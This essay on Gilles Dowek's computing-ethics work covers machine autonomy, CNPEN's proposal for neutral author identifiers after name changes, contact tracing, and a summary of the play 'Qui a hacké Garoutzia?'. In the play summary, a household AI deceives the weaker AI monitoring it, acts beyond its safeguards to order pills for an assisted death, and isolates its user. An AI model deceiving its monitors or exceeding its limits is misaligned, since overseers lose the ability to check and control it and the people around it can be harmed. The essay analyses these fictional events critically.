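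Unpredictability doesn't make a machine autonomous either. Dowek's list of papers at ENS Paris-Saclay includes a 2021 essay whose title asks whether we are freer because the world runs at random, a subject he had also spoken on in 2017 and 2019. Philosophers commonly answer that chance alone doesn't make us freer, because an act that results from a coin toss inside my head is no more mine than one that physics made inevitable. The same reasoning applies to programs. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice, but the randomness gives it no more control over the answer. Admission Post-Bac drew lots for places on some oversubscribed courses, but a rejected applicant's complaint was still against the ministry that used the lottery, not the random number generator.

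### A chatbot with written values

*Peut‑on être cruel envers une machine ?* (Carré, 2026) describes "Claude's Constitution", a January 2026 document from Anthropic, as the text that sets Claude's values. In one respect this is an improvement on the payslip program, where a start date can introduce a value unnoticed, because people can read the constitution and hold Anthropic to it. But the constitution states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and training still has to produce a model that behaves accordingly. If Claude departs from the constitution, Anthropic has to answer for that as well as for the text.

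Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic's rules have also forbidden prolonged and gratuitous cruelty towards Claude, which can end the conversation if a user persists. In August 2025 Anthropic had given two earlier versions of Claude the ability to end abusive conversations. It called this a precaution and said it was very uncertain about Claude's moral status.

A user who wants to continue a conversation that Claude has closed faces something like the tension in Dowek's chapter between a person's values and those in a programmed object. Anthropic chose the object's values in this case. Carré thinks the new rule seems to credit the machine with a kind of moral consciousness. Even if Claude did deserve protection, it would not follow that Claude could be blamed for anything. People have duties towards a newborn baby, for example, even though the baby is not responsible for anything. If Claude ends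 a conversation with someone who needed help and had insulted nobody, the complaint should go to Anthropic.

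## Names, personal data and the pandemic in his essays and columns

A name, like a start date in a payroll database, can bring in a value that nobody chose. CNPEN's *Rétroactivité d’un changement de nom dans les documents scientifiques numériques* (2023), an opinion on old names in scientific documents, gives the example of Camille Davant, who publishes scientific papers until 1991 and then takes the name Camille Daprès. The surnames are puns on the French for "before" and "after". Alice, who doesn't know about the change, looks up Camille Davant and finds that the papers stop in 1991. When she cites them, Camille Daprès gets no credit.

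Dowek was particularly interested in proper names and personal data, and remarked that personal data are now often "our email addresses or telephone numbers". Université Paris-Saclay reports that he proposed other ways for databases to handle a change of name, which prioritized respect for the individual and personal choice. His list of papers at ENS Paris-Saclay includes "La dynamique des noms propres" ("The dynamics of proper names"), from 2024.

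CNPEN's opinion examines several such alternatives. Dowek was one of eight people in the working group, but Éric Germain and Catherine Tessier were its rapporteurs, and the proposals belong to the committee.

### One person, two records

The difficulty arises when a database uses a name to identify a person. Take two records:

Article 17: by Camille Davant, 1990

Article 52: by Alice, 1998; cites Camille Davant, 1990

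Only the author's name connects Alice's citation to article 17. If the publisher changes that name from Camille Davant to Camille Daprès, the citation no longer matches anything. The publisher could also correct the citation, but Alice would have to agree because it is part of her text. Article 17's co-authors, if any, would also have to agree, and they would then know both names. Other archives may hold copies that nobody corrects. If another person is called Camille Davant, a program that replaces the name everywhere will rename that person too.

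Logic has an easier version of this problem. In the statement ∀x A[x], one can replace x with y without changing the meaning, provided one replaces it everywhere and y doesn't already stand for something else in A. One can check both conditions because a formula is short, whereas nobody can find every copy of a scientific paper. Many proof checkers avoid renaming by storing numbers in place of the variables and putting names back when they display the formula.

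CNPEN favoured a similar solution for people. The documents would contain a neutral identifier, a number that reveals nothing about its owner, and a separate table would connect it to a name:

Person 4821: Camille Daprès; formerly Camille Davant

Article 17: by person 4821, 1990

Article 52: by Alice, 1998; cites person 4821, 1990

When someone opens either article, the software looks up 4821 and displays the name that Camille currently wants. Changing the name requires editing only one line of the table, not the articles. Many scientists already have a suitable number, such as an ORCID, but it usually appears beside the name instead of replacing it.

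The display is harder to get right than the table. In French, a sentence about Camille may contain adjectives and participles that agree with the old gender, and in Slavic languages part of the name itself may change. The software would have to correct these without changing the scientific content. The committee wanted engineers to study this before anyone adopted the system.

### Who may see the old name

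People sometimes have good reasons to connect the two names. If Camille Davant made up data in 1990, Camille Daprès is still responsible for it. A promotion committee needs to know whether any of its members used to write papers with the candidate. CNPEN therefore wanted the table to keep every past name and to be accessible to people with a legitimate reason, including investigators of misconduct and researchers for whom the original name matters.

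But the connection can be dangerous, because some countries punish people for changing their gender or religion, and a person who is safe today may later have to travel to one of them. The committee left open which authority should maintain the table. This choice matters because the table would gather in one place the connections that people most want to hide, so a single leak could expose all of them.

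Inria's president had asked for the opinion in April 2022, after researchers requested that the institute delete or alter papers and archived software that showed a former identity. Some publishers had been replacing old names in published papers since 2021, following principles that the Committee on Publication Ethics endorses. These principles cover only first-name changes linked to a change of gender, and call for the replacement to be complete and invisible. CNPEN considered all kinds of requests, including those that follow a marriage or a religious conversion, and declined to rank the reasons. It also doubted that anyone could make such changes complete or invisible. A reader who finds an uncorrected copy learns both the old name and that someone tried to remove it.

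The committee described the conflict as one between a person's autonomy and the authenticity and integrity of documents. The neutral identifier serves both fairly well, but Camille controls only what ordinary readers see. The old name remains in the table, and Camille has to trust whoever keeps that table. Respect and personal choice, the values in Université Paris-Saclay's account of Dowek's work, might support giving Camille more control, but they don't settle what to do about the made-up data.

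The scheme would also do little for Camille's existing papers, because CNPEN thought it would be difficult or even impossible to apply it to all the copies already in circulation. It would help a doctoral student who has not yet published. For older work, the committee suggested that an author could deposit a new version under the new name while the archive kept the original. It wanted further study of whether to restrict access to the original.

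French law offers Camille less, because a change of name takes effect only for the future. The law does not treat it as correcting a mistake, since the old name was accurate at the time. On 14 April 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against a woman who had changed her name and legal sex and wanted a former employer to update its documents. It held that the GDPR did not require the employer to correct documents it had produced before the change. The committee thought that ethical reflection might raise different issues from the law and could influence how the law develops.

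### Two essays on the pandemic

In 2020 the right to connect one person's records with another's became an urgent public question, because health authorities wanted to know whom an infected person had met. Dowek worked on contact tracing at CNPEN and wrote two essays on the pandemic in his own name, both listed by ENS Paris-Saclay. "Les réseaux condition nécessaire du confinement et nouvel outil de santé publique" ("Networks, a necessary condition of lockdown and a new public health tool") appeared in *Pandémie 2020*, edited by Emmanuel Hirsch, another CNPEN member. "Éthique et informatique : les leçons d'une pandémie" ("Ethics and computing: the lessons of a pandemic") appeared in *Polethis* in 2021.

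The first title gives networks two roles in the crisis. Dowek's teaching shows how people used them to keep working during lockdown. According to Université Paris-Saclay, he sent his students videos of his lectures and used the online classes for discussion, and he kept this method when in-person teaching resumed.

Contact-tracing apps are an example of networks used for public health. They could warn people without using names, because phones that were close together could exchange random numbers. The numbers had to change often so that no one could use them to follow a person around a city. An author's identifier has to stay the same for a whole career, so removing the name protects Camille much less than it protects an app user.

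While he was still writing his column for *Pour la Science*, Dowek also began writing for the theatre.

### A household bot that remembers its owners

*Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who hacked Garoutzia?"), by Abiteboul, Devillers and Dowek (2023), is a comic detective play about a talking household assistant, or bot, that has three successive owners. The playwrights registered a first script in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Lisa Bretzner directed the first production, which opened at the Avignon fringe festival on 15 July 2023.

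The first owner, Aurline, is a rich author of 723 romantic novels who develops Alzheimer's disease. The manufacturer, BotPower, erases a bot's memories of its owner before passing it on, and Aurline begs her bot, Garou, not to forget her. She also wants to die before the disease destroys her mind, but the laws of robotics forbid Garou to help. Her niece Lisbeth, who has a doctorate from Paris-Saclay in lambda-calculus, a formal language for describing functions, starts changing Garou's code.

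An experienced bot is worth money, so BotPower deletes only part of its memory between owners instead of wiping it all. The function that does this is called Léthé, after the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth. Lisbeth finds a security flaw in it. She also changes the code so that Garou can break the laws of robotics. She insists that she hasn't instructed Garou to help Aurline die and has only given it the freedom to choose. Garou replies that it has no reason to use this freedom, but soon afterwards it decides that it can order the pills.

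Lisbeth's distinction doesn't clear her of responsibility. Abiteboul and Dowek's reasoning about the payslip program implies that a human being has to answer for the pills, and she is the obvious candidate. She weakened the safeguard to get a result she had been pressing Garou for.

After Aurline's death, the bot goes to her lover Torbya, a steelworker from the Urals, and takes the name Garouskaïa. When someone murders Torbya, a young programmer called Macsym buys the bot, and it becomes Garoutzia. It is supposed to remember nothing of its earlier owners, yet it knows the name of Aurline's cat. Garoutzia has already searched the web for its former self but found nothing, because it was looking for a female bot and Garou was male. The change of name and gender has hidden its past, much as Camille's new surname hid the later papers from Alice.

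Macsym and a police superintendent trace the bot's past through other records, such as a payment from a company in Jersey. Garoutzia also reveals some of this past itself. It has orders to keep its former owners' data confidential, but when Macsym asks whether Torbya hacked it, it answers no. Macsym points out that it has just admitted that Torbya was its owner. CNPEN saw a similar risk in changing names, because a reader or a search engine could work out the change from small inconsistencies.

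The publisher's summary raises the question of whether a bot's false empathy can influence what people do, and Macsym's story suggests that it can. He tells Garoutzia that he really feels cold and pain, while it only simulates them. But he confides in it after his girlfriend leaves him, and he gives up psychoanalysis. His analyst, Dr Lacan, warns him that the bot has cut him off from his friends and makes all his decisions. Her warning is easy to dismiss because she is a comic figure chasing payment for missed sessions. Yet the only friends the audience sees him make are people he meets through the bot.

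BotPower eventually reaches a similar conclusion. It tells Macsym that a test has found a risk of psychological harm to him and that Garoutzia chose to reset itself, then offers him a newer model at 25 per cent off for the first year. The company may be right about the harm, but it has a replacement to sell, and Lisbeth discovers that the company, not Garoutzia, decided to erase the bot's memory. BotPower had earlier used a second AI to monitor Garoutzia, but Garoutzia had learned to lie to it. The bot explains that it could do this because the monitor was less intelligent. Engineers who use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one face the same difficulty.

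Lisbeth steals a backup and restores Garoutzia, which promises to keep its humans' memory alive for many years. Aurline asked for this, and Lisbeth hopes to live on in the bot's memory too. But nobody asked Torbya whether he wanted it. He used to unplug the bot when he brought women home, and after his death it told Macsym about his father's beatings and his criminal record.
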